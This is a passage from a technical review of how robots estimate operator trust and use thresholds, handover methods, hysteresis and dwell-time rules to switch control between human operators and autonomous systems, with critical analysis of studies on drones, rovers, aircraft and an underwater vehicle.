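The size of a typical change in the trust estimate differs between people, so Xu did not use the same two thresholds for everyone. For the participant whose fitted weights appear in the previous section, 15 seconds of complete failure lowers expected trust by only about 0.05 if the robot's performance is the only evidence. A threshold of −0.08 would have no effect until this operator intervened or pressed "trust lost".

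TACtiC's thresholds come from the same sessions that train each person's copy of OPTIMo. In the drone trial, these sessions gave about 20 minutes of data per person. To set the loss threshold, the software finds the largest negative trust shift during each intervention and takes the median. To set the gain threshold, it finds the largest positive trust shift between each intervention and the operator's next "trust gained" press, and again takes the median. For example, if the largest falls in trust during five interventions were 0.03, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15, the loss threshold would be −0.08.

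An advantage of this procedure is that the thresholds and the later trust shifts come from the same estimator. If OPTIMo's trust estimates change unusually little for one person, that person's thresholds are correspondingly small.

Because the loss threshold is a median, the robot would have reacted to about half of the interventions in the training data, those with the larger falls in trust. OPTIMo also treats an intervention as evidence of lower trust, so part of each fall may result from the intervention itself. The program is supposed to prompt the operator to step in, but the threshold may often be crossed only after she has already done so.

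For this procedure, Xu assumes that operators intervene every time the robot misbehaves or struggles with a blurred image, and that they press "trust gained" once the robot has learned from the correction.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the first assumption. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same failures. Participants could step in once per tunnel system by marking a point for the robot to drive to. This gave them part of the path planning but not the steering. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants were experienced, but the 11 intermediate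 operators also waited longer than the 11 novices.

The study did not estimate trust, but its result suggests that TACtiC would collect less complete data from patient operators. Problems they tolerate never count as interventions. If they wait more than 15 seconds before taking over, the highest trust estimate from before the problem may have left the window, which would make the recorded fall too small.

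The second assumption may also fail for operators who seldom report their approval. An operator who strictly follows Xu's instruction to press "unchanged" by default will report few rises in trust from which to calculate a gain threshold.

Xu argues that the software does not need to know why an operator intervenes. Trust hardly falls when operators take over to point the robot at a new target, so these interventions should have little effect on the thresholds. That is true if target changes are rare. Suppose an operator intervenes twice because of failures, with falls in trust of 0.12 and 0.10, and three times to change the target, with falls of 0.01 each. The median fall is then 0.01, and the robot will slow down at almost any dip in trust. Target changes were common in Xu's tasks, so the thresholds may have been more sensitive than intended for some operators.

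Thresholds may also not transfer between tasks. Xu saved time in the self-driving vehicle trial by reusing the trust models from the drone trial. The average error in predicting trust ratings was 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the drone. Xu suspects that people became more cautious inside an expensive research vehicle, and many were visibly stressed during the practice session. A fall in trust that was unusual for someone watching a simulated drone may have been routine for the same person in a moving car.

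### Counting completed and interrupted commands

A much simpler system needs no trust scale and no training sessions. In 2014, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, described a robot that estimates trust from the commands its operator lets it finish. They call this an "inverse" estimate because most earlier software calculated how far one machine should trust another, while theirs calculates how far a person trusts the machine. The formula is:

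trust = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + … + wₙ × cₙ

Each c is +1 if the robot completed a command and −1 if the operator interrupted it. The weight w is between 0 and 1, so that an interruption after an injury can count for more than an interruption after a slow drive.

When the total reaches +5, the robot classifies its current behaviour as trustworthy and keeps it. When the total falls to −5, the robot changes its behaviour and starts counting again from zero. Between these thresholds, it continues as before and keeps counting. In the tests, the operators were computer programs, and the robot never handed over control. It could set its speed between 0.5 and 10 metres per second and its target distance from obstacles between 0.1 and 2 metres.

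These are level thresholds, but they apply to a total that restarts with each new behaviour. The total is not limited to a 15-second window, so a gradual loss of trust can eventually trigger a change. If the operator keeps interrupting slightly more commands than she lets the robot complete, the total will almost certainly reach −5 unless it reaches +5 first.

Floyd and colleagues say that they chose +5 and −5 to allow for some fluctuation in trust while still identifying good and bad behaviours quickly. Suppose, for example, that every command has a weight of 1 and that the operator interrupts 40% of commands at random. With thresholds of +5 and −5, the robot accepts the behaviour 88% of the time, after an average of about 19 commands. With thresholds of +2 and −2, it needs only about 4 commands but accepts the behaviour just 69% of the time. Wider thresholds therefore make the outcome less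 dependent on chance, but the robot takes longer to reach it. With either pair, the robot will usually accept any behaviour under which completed commands outnumber interrupted ones, so widening the thresholds does not make the standard stricter.

Of the three simulated operators, one usually interrupted when a drive took more than 15 seconds, another when the robot hit an obstacle, and the third in both cases. The thresholds were the same for all three, but the robot still found suitable settings for each. For example, it never settled on a speed below 3.5 metres per second with the operator who cared about speed.

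The number of behaviours the robot tried before accepting one varied widely, however. In *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric* (2014), the same researchers counted failed commands as well as interrupted ones. When the robot searched at random, it needed an average of 2.8 attempts for the operator who cared about safety and 27 for the one who cared about both safety and speed. Each rejected behaviour requires at least five failed or interrupted commands, so the second operator faced at least 130 of them on average. A real person would probably have switched the robot off. When the robot could reuse solutions from earlier runs, the second operator's average fell to 1.8 attempts.

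The shared thresholds worked because the simulated operators interrupted whenever something displeased them. A real operator who dislikes a behaviour but rarely interrupts would push the total up to +5, and the robot would keep that behaviour. Floyd and colleagues also assume that operators rarely interrupt because of a change of plan, but such interruptions were not rare in Xu's experiments.

### Three types of trust dynamics

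People also differ in how their trust changes over time. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, analysed data from 39 people who used an automatic detector to find threats in images from four simulated drones. The detector was right 70% to 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and Guo and Yang compared these ratings with a model in which successes and failures gradually add up, much like the one by Dagdanov and colleagues. They found three types of people:

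- Bayesian decision makers raise their trust after successes and lower it after failures, and their trust settles down with experience.
- Oscillators have trust that swings widely and does not follow the model.
- Disbelievers have very low trust throughout.

*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same types among 130 people working with a less accurate detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. The table shows the size of each group, its typical trust rating (a geometric mean calculated from the published averages) and the model's average error. In both experiments, real people worked with simulated drones, but control never switched between them.

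| Type | People | Typical trust | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision maker | 91 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Disbeliever | 25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Oscillator | 14 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

A shared level threshold suits Bayesian decision makers best, because their trust is fairly stable and the model predicts it well. A change threshold might rarely trigger a switch for them. With the average weights that Chung and Yang fitted to this group, five detector failures in a row at the start lower trust only from 0.64 to 0.63. Some people in the group may have larger swings than these averages suggest, but a threshold of −0.08 would be too coarse for many Bayesian decision makers.

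Disbelievers' trust is nearly always below a level threshold of 0.4, so a robot that hands over control at that point would leave them steering almost all the time. They may want this, since they were more confident in their own performance than Bayesian decision makers (5.1 against 4.1 on a 7-point scale). But their caution made them do worse on a second, simultaneous task. They checked the detector's advice in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers, without finding threats significantly better. A change threshold would rarely be crossed, because a person whose trust is 0.12 would have to lose two thirds of it to cross a threshold of −0.08.

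Oscillators would cross either kind of threshold repeatedly. Estimates of their trust are also less reliable. If an oscillator's real trust is 0.6, an error of 0.24 gives the estimate about a 20% chance of falling below 0.4, nearly twice the chance with OPTIMo's average error. The software could not easily tell switches caused by real swings in trust from those caused by estimation errors.

A robot could use a different threshold for each type of operator if it knew the operator's type in advance. Chung and Yang tried to predict type from seven characteristics, including extraversion, neuroticism and expectations of automation. Their prediction was right for 70% of the people they tested it on. However, 70% of all participants were Bayesian decision makers, so assigning everyone to that type would have done about as well. The method identified some disbelievers and oscillators, but a test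 group of about 26 people would contain only around eight of them. Observing an operator's trust during a practice session may be a more reliable way to choose a threshold.

### The operator's own threshold

The level of trust at which the same person takes over can change within minutes. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a two-seat aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot on board. The plane taxied and flew for about 200 hours in tests between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed videos and flight data and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the autopilot and how much trust they had required. In this account, a pilot takes over when required trust rises above actual trust.

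The required trust depended on the phase of flight. It was very low during taxiing, when the plane moved slowly and mistakes had minor consequences. It rose during take-off, when the pilot kept a hand over the switch that disengages the autopilot. It fell once the plane was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, and was highest during landing.

A fixed threshold cannot account for changes in how much trust an operator requires. Suppose a pilot's trust is steady at 0.7, and she requires 0.2 for taxiing and 0.8 for landing. A shared threshold of 0.5 leaves the autopilot in charge during the landing, when she wants to take over. If her trust drops to 0.4 while taxiing, the same threshold gives her control that she does not need. A threshold on changes in trust does not solve the landing problem, because her requirement changes while her trust stays the same.

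The test pilot also sometimes took over during taxiing for a reason that had little to do with trust. The autopilot accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would, and the pilot grew impatient. Wang and colleagues represent this as a rise in the required trust while actual trust stays about the same. Thresholds fitted to such interventions would partly reflect the pilot's impatience.

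Unlike most research on trust thresholds, this study involved real pilots who could take over a real aircraft. But no software estimated the pilots' trust or switched modes. The pilots and engineers reconstructed that trust afterwards, partly from signs such as when the pilot had disengaged the autopilot, so it is not surprising that the curves cross when the pilot intervenes. The order of the phases is plausible, but the numbers are too imprecise to program into an autopilot.

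Two recent papers on ground robots and human-robot teams also argue against a single fixed threshold. *Tele-Traversability* points out that an operator may trust a robot's map of the terrain but not its choice of path or speed. A single trust score for the whole robot would not show which functions the operator wants to take over. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends that teams write down in advance when the level of autonomy will change, including any numerical thresholds, and take possible harm into account. A team would have to reduce the autonomy of an unreliable drone near civilians, but could leave that of a trusted rover mapping an empty building unchanged.

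Designers could set a separate threshold for each phase of a mission, requiring more trust where mistakes are more dangerous. They could also calculate the switching point from the penalty for using each mode and the operator's likelihood of overriding the robot. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) does this for a simulated drone.

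## Which way control moves, and how the handover is carried out

Most designs give the person control when estimated trust falls below a threshold, as in the coastline example. Conlon and colleagues made a similar assumption when they measured trust by how much of the driving people left to the robot. Yue Wang, Laura Humphrey and two colleagues did the opposite in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*. Their system, from Clemson University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, prompts the operator to plan a robot's path when trust rises.

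### The case for each rule

Giving control to the operator when trust falls makes sense if the robot can't safely continue alone. A drone that has lost the waterline will keep drifting inland, but an operator can often still find the shore in the same camera image. An operator who has lost trust may also be watching more closely, which would make it easier to take over.

Giving the operator control when trust falls only helps if she can do better than the robot at that moment. She needs a clear view, a link without long delays and enough attention to spare. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Manolis Chiou and colleagues name two general conditions for handing over control. The operator must be willing to take it and give it up, and whoever receives it must be able to correct the problem. A fall in trust doesn't guarantee either condition. An operator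 may distrust a drone because it looks unsteady in the wind, but fly it worse than the autonomous controller did.

The Clemson rule suits a robot whose own planner is safe but overcautious. The planner divides the ground into cells and treats a whole cell as blocked if an obstacle occupies any part of it. Two rocks that each fill only a corner of a cell can therefore close off a gap that the robot could easily drive through. Smaller cells would reveal the gap but require much more computation. A person can see the gap through the robot's camera and draw a path through it. This path is shorter than the robot's detour but riskier, because the person knows only what the robot has sensed so far.

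The robot still has to follow the path by itself, so the operator must trust it to stay on course between the rocks and to detect any others in the way. If she does not, it is better to leave the robot on its detour.

Under both rules, a fall in trust moves control towards the option the designers consider safer, which is the person for the coastline drone and the automatic planner for the Clemson robots. But the automatic planner is only as safe as the robot's sensors. If the operator has lost trust because a robot keeps missing rocks, the Clemson rule leaves that robot planning its own route. The operator also cannot step in unasked, because the design assumes that people plan a path only when a robot requests one.

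### How the Clemson system calculates trust

In the scenario, one operator supervises several robots that must visit a set of destinations without hitting obstacles or each other. The robots know the destinations from the start but discover the obstacles along the way. The software keeps a separate trust estimate for each robot, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives more destinations to robots with higher estimates. It calculates expected trust at time step t with this equation:

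T(t) = A·T(t−1) + B₁·R(t) − B₂·R(t−1) + C₁·H(t) − C₂·H(t−1) + D₁·F(t) − D₂·F(t−1)

T is trust, R is the robot's performance, H is the operator's performance and F is faults. The other letters are weights, which researchers can fit to data from experiments with people. The equation subtracts the earlier value of each factor, so an improvement raises trust more than steady good performance does.

**Robot performance** combines a robot's share of the obstacles the team has found with its share of the goals the team has reached. For example, if three robots have each found two obstacles and reached one goal, and both shares count equally, each robot has a performance of 0.33. If Robot 1 then reaches another goal, its performance rises to 0.42, while that of the other two falls to 0.29, even though their own results haven't changed.

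**Human performance** depends on workload, which rises towards 1 while the operator is planning a path and falls towards 0 while she is not:

workload(t) = workload(t−1) + (m − workload(t−1)) / τ

Here m is 1 while the operator is helping a robot and 0 otherwise, and τ determines how slowly her workload changes. For the robot she is helping, human performance is 1 − workload^(s+1), where s is the number of obstacles within the robot's sensing range. For every other robot, it is 1 − workload.

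With τ set at 100, for example, 50 steps of planning raise workload from 0 to about 0.39. If two obstacles are near the robot the operator is helping, human performance is 0.94 for that robot and 0.61 for the others. The formula gives the operator a higher planning performance in more cluttered places. The researchers based this on their view that people have the greatest advantage over the software there, not on a count of people's planning errors.

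**Faults** are the negative of the number of obstacle cells the robot entered before sensing the obstacle, divided by the number of obstacles it has detected. A robot that has entered one such cell and detected five obstacles has a fault value of −0.2. The software lowers its estimate of trust in the robot even if the operator planned the path that led into the cell.

As in OPTIMo, the software then corrects the expected trust using the operator's reactions, button presses and ratings. But OPTIMo treats taking over as a sign of low trust, whereas here a person who agrees to plan a robot's path probably trusts it. A designer who changes the direction of the switch therefore has to change the estimator too.

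### From the request to the automatic return

A switch to human path planning and back goes through these steps:

1. For each robot, the software finds the most probable trust value and subtracts the value from the previous time step.
2. If any increase is larger than a change threshold, the robot with the largest increase requests a path from the operator.
3. The operator accepts by pressing a coloured button on a gamepad. Until then, the robot follows its own plan.
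4. She clicks a series of points on a map with a mouse, and the robot drives itself from one to the next.
5. Meanwhile, a monitoring program checks the robot's distance from every obstacle it detects.
6. If the robot comes too close to an obstacle, or has left the area with obstacles, its own planner takes over again. Coming too close also counts as a fault, which lowers trust and may lead the software to give some of the robot's destinations to others.

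Only path planning switches between the operator and the robot. The robot's software controls its low-level motion throughout, so neither mode is teleoperation. The main physical difference is that the robot moves only up, down, left or right between the centres of cells when it plans its own path, but can move in any direction between points set by the operator.

The software built by Wang, Humphrey and colleagues uses recent increases in estimated trust rather than its level, although they describe their main idea as switching to the human once trust is sufficient. With a threshold of 0.05, a robot whose estimated trust jumps from 0.20 to 0.26 can request a human path, while one that stays at 0.90 cannot. *Analysis and Synthesis of Effective Human-Robot Interaction at Varying Levels* (Spencer, 2015) describes an earlier version of the system that paired the operator with the robot that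 had the highest trust. This fits the argument for the rule better, since the operator needs to trust the robot that is about to squeeze between two rocks.

The most probable trust value can also jump when the evidence conflicts, as Xu found with OPTIMo. Such a jump could easily exceed 0.05 and trigger a request that has little to do with the operator's attitude.

Another difference between the two directions is that human planning begins only if the operator consents, whereas automatic planning resumes without her consent. The researchers assume that her consent will depend on how her trust has changed and whether she is busy. The design allows for an alert when automatic planning resumes, but the simulated version gives none, so she has to notice for herself that the robot has stopped following her path. If she is looking at another robot, she may think her plan is still in use.

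An automatic return near an obstacle is still a sensible safeguard, because waiting for consent could cause a collision. It would be harder outdoors than in the simulation, where the robots have no momentum and can stop as soon as the monitor detects a problem. A real rover needs room to brake, so the designer would have to add the braking distance, and some allowance for sensor delays, to the minimum gap.

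Wang, Humphrey and colleagues also prove that the robots will eventually reach every goal, even with occasional human planning. Their proof assumes that a clear route connects every pair of unblocked cells and that human control always ends after a finite time. It does not show that human planning gets the robots to their goals sooner.

### The simulated run

In a demonstration of the whole system, a person used the gamepad and mouse to supervise three simulated robots with seven goals between them. The software took about four minutes to fit the trust model to data from a training session of about two and a half minutes. The change threshold was 0.05, although the paper's illustration of the interface shows 0.07.

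| Time step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 124 | All three robots had reached their first goals. Trust in Robot 3 rose by more than the threshold, the robot requested a path, and the operator planned one. |
| 246 | Robot 3 detected an unknown obstacle on the human path. The software recorded a fault, trust in Robot 3 fell, and Robot 1 received one of its goals. |
| 342 | Robot 3 reached its last remaining goal. |
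| 366 | Robot 1 came across obstacles, which raised trust in it. It requested a path, and the operator planned one between the obstacles. |
| 475 | Robot 2 reached its last goal, having planned its own paths throughout. |
| 572 | Robot 1 reached its last goal, including the one it had received from Robot 3. |

The run shows that the request, the human plan, the monitor and the automatic return can work together. The researchers did not repeat the mission with automatic planning alone, so the run does not show whether human planning saves time. Robot 2 finished 97 steps before Robot 1 without any human help, but it also had one fewer goal.

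One of the two human plans ended in a fault. In Spencer's simulation of the earlier version, the first human path also nearly led to a collision, and the robot then backed into the previous cell and lost its remaining tasks. Two runs are far too few to estimate how often this would happen. They do show that the human paths carry a real risk, and that the benefit of the rule depends on how much time successful shortcuts save and what is lost when shortcuts fail, which neither run measures. The later run also contains no example of a refusal, because the operator accepted both requests.

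A more basic problem with the trust data is that the operator had written instructions on which answer to give. Every 35 time steps, she reported in a window whether her trust in each robot had risen, fallen or stayed the same. She was to choose "Gain" when a robot reached a goal or found an obstacle beside its path, and "Lose" when a robot had to change its path because of an obstacle or another robot, or when an unknown obstacle interrupted a human plan. An operator impressed by how neatly a robot had avoided a rock would still have had to report a loss of trust.

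These answers record events more than the operator's attitude. Most of the events were already in the robots' own data, so the software counted them twice. A separate rating every 100 steps gave the operator more freedom but was too infrequent to explain a sudden rise. The run therefore cannot show that the robots requested help when the operator really trusted them more.

The calculated trust also changed for reasons that might not affect a real operator's trust. It fell for Robot 2 at steps 125 and 367, just after the operator began planning for another robot, because her rising workload lowered the human-performance term and not because of anything Robot 2 did.

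### Consent or forced handover

The software can ask for permission before moving control in either direction, or it can make the change by itself. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared these methods at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. They recruited 24 qualified Army pilots, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The study involved no robot, and the software switched tasks when it estimated that a pilot's workload was too high or too low, not when trust changed.

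The pilots worked at a desktop simulator with four tasks: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel between tanks. The software calculated workload from the combination of things happening at each moment. When workload rose above an upper threshold, the software picked the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. When workload fell below a lower threshold, it picked a task to give back to the pilot.

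With voluntary handover, an on-screen switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the software switched control and the pilot could not undo it. Each pilot completed four 10-minute sessions, using both methods with and without a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds. The simulator sometimes paused so the pilots could answer questions about what was happening.

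| Average result | Voluntary, no panel | Voluntary, with panel | Forced, no panel | Forced, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Awareness of current details (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Radio task score (0 to 100) | 62 | 77 | 48 | 41 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 62 | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| Rated trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
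| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 12% | 14% | 18% | 33% |

Pilots understood the situation better with voluntary handover (p < .001), which is the clearest result in its favour. But one of the questions was which tasks had recently been automated. Pilots who had operated the switches themselves would almost certainly know, so this question may have enlarged the difference. Pilots were slightly more aware of current details, such as which lights were on, with forced handover (p = .020).

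Radio scores were also higher under voluntary handover (p < .001). The automation was set to score about 80 on this task, well above what pilots averaged under forced handover. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from pilots choosing to leave the radio to the software rather than from handling the calls better themselves.

Although each request gave the pilots an extra decision to make, Vogl and colleagues found that the handover method had no significant overall effect on workload (p = .205). This is encouraging for designers who want to use requests, but 24 pilots may be too few to reveal a small increase in workload.

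Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handover improves trust. The methods differed when questionnaires, use of the automation and eye movements were analysed together (p = .002). When each measure was analysed separately, only the time spent looking at the automated fuel task differed reliably (p = .049), and the trust questionnaires did not. The researchers interpret less looking as more trust. It could also mean that pilots who had chosen to hand over a task already knew its state, while those who had lost it without warning had to check what the software was doing.

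The recommendation to hide the extra panel during demanding flights rests on mixed evidence. Pilots coordinated the tasks less efficiently when the panel was visible, which the study counted as higher workload. Vogl and colleagues also report that hiding the panel helped pilots anticipate what would happen next, but the average anticipation scores were higher with the panel (0.72 and 0.54) than without it (0.21 and 0.36). A short explanation attached to each request might take less attention than a permanent display, but the study did not test one.

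Another limit is that pilots under the forced method could neither refuse a change nor reverse it afterwards, whereas most field robots let the operator take over at any time. The results may therefore exaggerate the harm of a forced handover that the operator can immediately cancel. Vogl and colleagues would keep forced changes for emergencies, and would give the pilot a clear reason and a quick way to regain control.

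Forced switching did better in an experiment by Chiou and colleagues, in which 16 people guided a simulated rescue robot through a maze-like arena while also solving puzzles with rotated shapes. The trigger was the robot's speed, again not trust. The software compared that speed with an ideal planner's, and when the robot was too slow, it switched from teleoperation to autonomy or the reverse, so steering passed between the operator and the robot.

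When only the software could switch, the task took an average of 392 seconds, compared with 418 when only the operators could. Workload ratings were also lower, at 29 out of 100 compared with 44. The same people had done the operator-only trials in an earlier experiment, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, the result shows that a forced handover can relieve an operator whose attention has shifted from the robot to another task.

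The advantage disappeared when 12 people drove a real robot through offices and a corridor, with both the operator and the software able to switch modes. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvred slowly around a box. The software was still measuring progress towards the original destination, so it classed this as poor progress and switched to autonomous mode, and the operators took control back. A forced handover based on trust could go wrong in the same way, because an operator who changes plan can appear to have lost trust in the robot.

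Operators may also become more willing to accept such switches with experience. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) reports that people's trust in a robot that could start mode switches grew over several sessions. Participants with an average or strong belief that they control what happens to them were comfortable letting the robot's software navigate. A designer might therefore begin with requests to switch and later offer automatic switching to operators who want it.

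The designer also has to decide what the robot does when nobody answers a request. The Clemson robots can continue on their own cautious routes, so an operator who misses a request loses only the chance of a shortcut. Spencer also simulated an underwater vehicle that stops when it detects an obstacle about 20 metres ahead and waits for the operator to send a new path. Its trigger is a calculation that weighs the danger of getting closer against the disadvantage of stopping, not a trust estimate. Stopping works in the still water Spencer simulated, but a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, and a boat in a current will drift while it waits. Such vehicles need a holding manoeuvre, such as circling or keeping position against the current, to wait safely for consent.

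## How often control changes hands, and how rapid switching is prevented

Asking for consent does not help an operator much if a new request arrives every few seconds. Rapid switching means changing modes repeatedly, too quickly for a person to take up or release control properly. It can happen with any single threshold, even if the operator's trust never changes.

If the coastline drone's operator has a steady trust of 0.4, exactly the drone's threshold, small errors might produce estimates of 0.41, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.38. With a new estimate every three seconds, control would change hands three times in nine seconds. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that two successive estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold is arccos(r) / π, where r is the correlation between their errors. That gives about ten switches a minute if the errors are uncorrelated, three if r is 0.9, and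 one if r is 0.99.

Handing control to the operator can also correct the poor tracking that triggered the handover. When the operator steers the drone back over the waterline, its camera finds the boundary again, and a performance-based estimate of trust starts to rise. The software then returns control to the autonomous system, and the cycle repeats at the next patch of wet sand.

### Separate thresholds for switching on and off

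One way to prevent rapid switching is to hand control to the operator when estimated trust falls below 0.4, and return it to the autonomous system only when the estimate rises above 0.6. Between these values, control stays where it is. Engineers call this hysteresis, and TACtiC uses a version of it, with paired thresholds for losses and gains of trust.

*Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2017) describes a similar rule for a boat that chooses among several automatic controllers, with no operator involved. The software scores each controller, with lower scores being better, and changes to a rival only if:

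(1 + h) × rival's score ≤ current controller's score

With h at 0.25, for example, control switches only if the competing controller's score is at least 20% lower than the current one's, so a small advantage that might not last doesn't trigger a switch.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a gap of this kind guarantees a minimum time between switches, because the score behind the decision changes continuously and needs time to cross the gap. A trust estimate may jump across it instead. For the OPTIMo participant described earlier, a complete failure of the robot would take over a minute to lower expected trust from 0.6 to 0.4, but a single intervention could move the estimate that far in one step.

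The gap between the two thresholds also has to be wide compared with the estimator's errors. If real trust stays at 0.5, and successive errors are unrelated and typically 0.16, a single threshold at 0.5 causes a switch every 6 seconds on average. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 extend this only to 11 seconds, and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 to 28 seconds. But with the widest gap, the robot would stay in autonomous mode even if the operator's trust dropped from 0.9 to 0.35.

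### A minimum time between switches

A timer can enforce a pause between switches, however much the trust estimate jumps. Control engineers call the time between two switches the dwell time. The simplest rule sets a minimum dwell time, such as 30 seconds.

A strict 30-second minimum between switches can be dangerous in the field. If the coastline drone loses the waterline 5 seconds after returning to autonomous mode, the rule leaves it drifting for another 25 seconds, or 125 metres at 5 metres per second. The timer should therefore restrict only switches made by the software, and the operator should be able to take over at any moment.

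A more flexible rule limits the average. *A Switched Adaptive Control Framework for Aerial Manipulators Under Dynamic Transitions* (2026), which concerns drones with robotic arms, uses a standard definition that allows some short intervals if longer ones make up for them:

number of switches in a period ≤ N₀ + (length of the period / average dwell time)

N₀ is a small allowance for bursts of switching. If N₀ is 2 and the average dwell time is 30 seconds, the system can switch up to 4 times in one minute but no more than 22 in ten minutes. This limit is better at keeping the machine stable than at protecting the operator, who may find four handovers in one minute too many.

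The timer can also apply to switches in only one direction. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023), a cautious controller takes over when the risk becomes too high, and the normal controller resumes only after the risk has been acceptable for T seconds. A trust-based robot could offer control to the operator as soon as estimated trust fell below the threshold, but take it back only after the estimate had stayed above the threshold for 20 seconds, so that a brief overestimate of trust would not cause a switch.

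### A switching cost that fades with time

Spencer used a softer timer in a simulated underwater vehicle. The software calculates the expected cost of autonomous mode and of manual control, and chooses the cheaper one. To discourage rapid switching, it adds an extra cost to whichever mode is not in use:

extra cost = Q × ξ, where ξ = 1 − Δt / T

Δt is the time since the last switch, Q is the initial size of the extra cost, and T is the time it takes to fall to zero, where it stays until the next switch. If Q is 10 and T is 30 seconds, a switch must save more than 10 units of cost immediately after the previous one, but only more than 5 units after 15 seconds. Spencer preferred this to a strict minimum time between switches because the vehicle can still request manual control in an emergency. In this example, a failure that would cost 50 units triggers a switch at any time.

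The same idea would work with a trust threshold. A robot that has just resumed autonomous mode could lower its threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, then raise it back over the next 30 seconds. During that time, only a large drop in trust would trigger a handover.

### The underwater vehicle in a current

Spencer's controller does not use trust. Its main cost formula adds up the following at each time step:

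cost = ZᵀQZ + UᵀRU

Z contains the operator's workload and the vehicle's errors, including those in depth, heading and speed. U contains the fin angles and motor speed. The matrices Q and R weight each item, and this Q is separate from the Q in the fading cost. Squaring the errors makes large ones count far more than small ones. The software compares possible sequences of modes over a limited time ahead, discards those that are clearly redundant, and uses the first mode of the sequence with the lowest cost. Switching to manual control counts as teleoperation because it gives the operator control of the fins and motor.

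The simulated operator was another mathematical controller, with the same formula as the autonomous one but different weights. The penalty for moving the rudder was 100 instead of 500, since Spencer expected a person to steer more forcefully. Penalties for changing depth and motor speed were higher, since a person would find it harder to keep these steady. Workload rose during manual control and fell otherwise, following the same type of equation as in the Clemson system. Higher workload increased the penalty for manual control but did not make the simulated operator steer worse.

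The vehicle had to pass within 5 metres of eight waypoints along a semicircle with a radius of 300 metres. A cross-current of 0.3 metres per second ran through the middle 200 metres of the course, but the autonomous controller was designed for still water.

| Result | Autonomous only | Manual only | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints reached | 3, then stuck at the fourth | 8 | 8 |
| Total time | – | 470 s | 471 s |
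| Time under manual control | 0 s | 470 s | 268 s |
| Highest workload (0 to 1) | – | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from waypoints | 2.78 m (first four) | 2.32 m | 2.43 m |

Spencer's description of the switching run includes seven mode changes:

1. The vehicle started under manual control because it was far off its intended line, and switched to autonomous mode once it was on course.
2. Just after the first waypoint it overshot, and the cost of the error was high enough to override the fading cost. Manual control resumed.
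3. After this brief correction, the vehicle returned to autonomous mode.
4. It switched to manual control in the current.
5. It switched back to autonomous mode just before leaving the current.
6. It overshot the seventh waypoint and switched to manual control.
7. It switched to autonomous mode for the finish.

Manual control came in four periods averaging 67 seconds. A person could manage periods of that length, but might not manage the brief correction after the first waypoint. The simulated operator took over instantly, while a real one would have needed time to look at the display and work out where the vehicle was heading. Spencer does not report a run without the fading cost, so it is unclear how many switches that cost prevented.

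Spencer also varied the current's width, position and strength in 27 simulations. The strongest current was three times as fast as the weakest, but the share of time the simulated operator was in control varied little, averaging 57% with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. This suggests that the current was not the main reason for manual control. In the original run, the vehicle would have needed about 100 seconds to cross the current at its normal speed of 2 metres per second, so more than half of the 268 seconds of manual control must have occurred elsewhere on the course.

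The simulation shows that a cost-based rule can alternate between two controllers and finish a course that one of them cannot. It provides little evidence about the value of a human operator, because the simulated operator's main advantage was a lower penalty on using the rudder. An automatic controller with the same setting might have handled the current just as well.

### Trust as the setting for another threshold

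Another way to keep trust from hovering around a threshold is to hold it constant during each task. Roehr and Shi, in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, proposed this for a team of robots exploring the Moon. Their robot continues autonomously only while:

robot's self-confidence > 1 − trust

The robot's self-confidence is its estimate of the chance that it will complete the task, and it changes as the task proceeds. In Lee and Moray's work, self-confidence refers to the operator's instead. Trust sets the threshold, and the switch is triggered when the robot's self-confidence falls to it. With trust at 0.8, the robot requests help when its self-confidence falls to 0.2. With trust at 0.3, it requests help at 0.7.

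Roehr and Shi calculate trust from the robot's past success rate at the task, so their value may differ from how much the operator trusts the robot. An unfamiliar robot starts with a trust of 0.5. In their example, it needs 100 completed attempts and a success rate of at least 80% before it can move to a higher level of autonomy, so the threshold changes very slowly.

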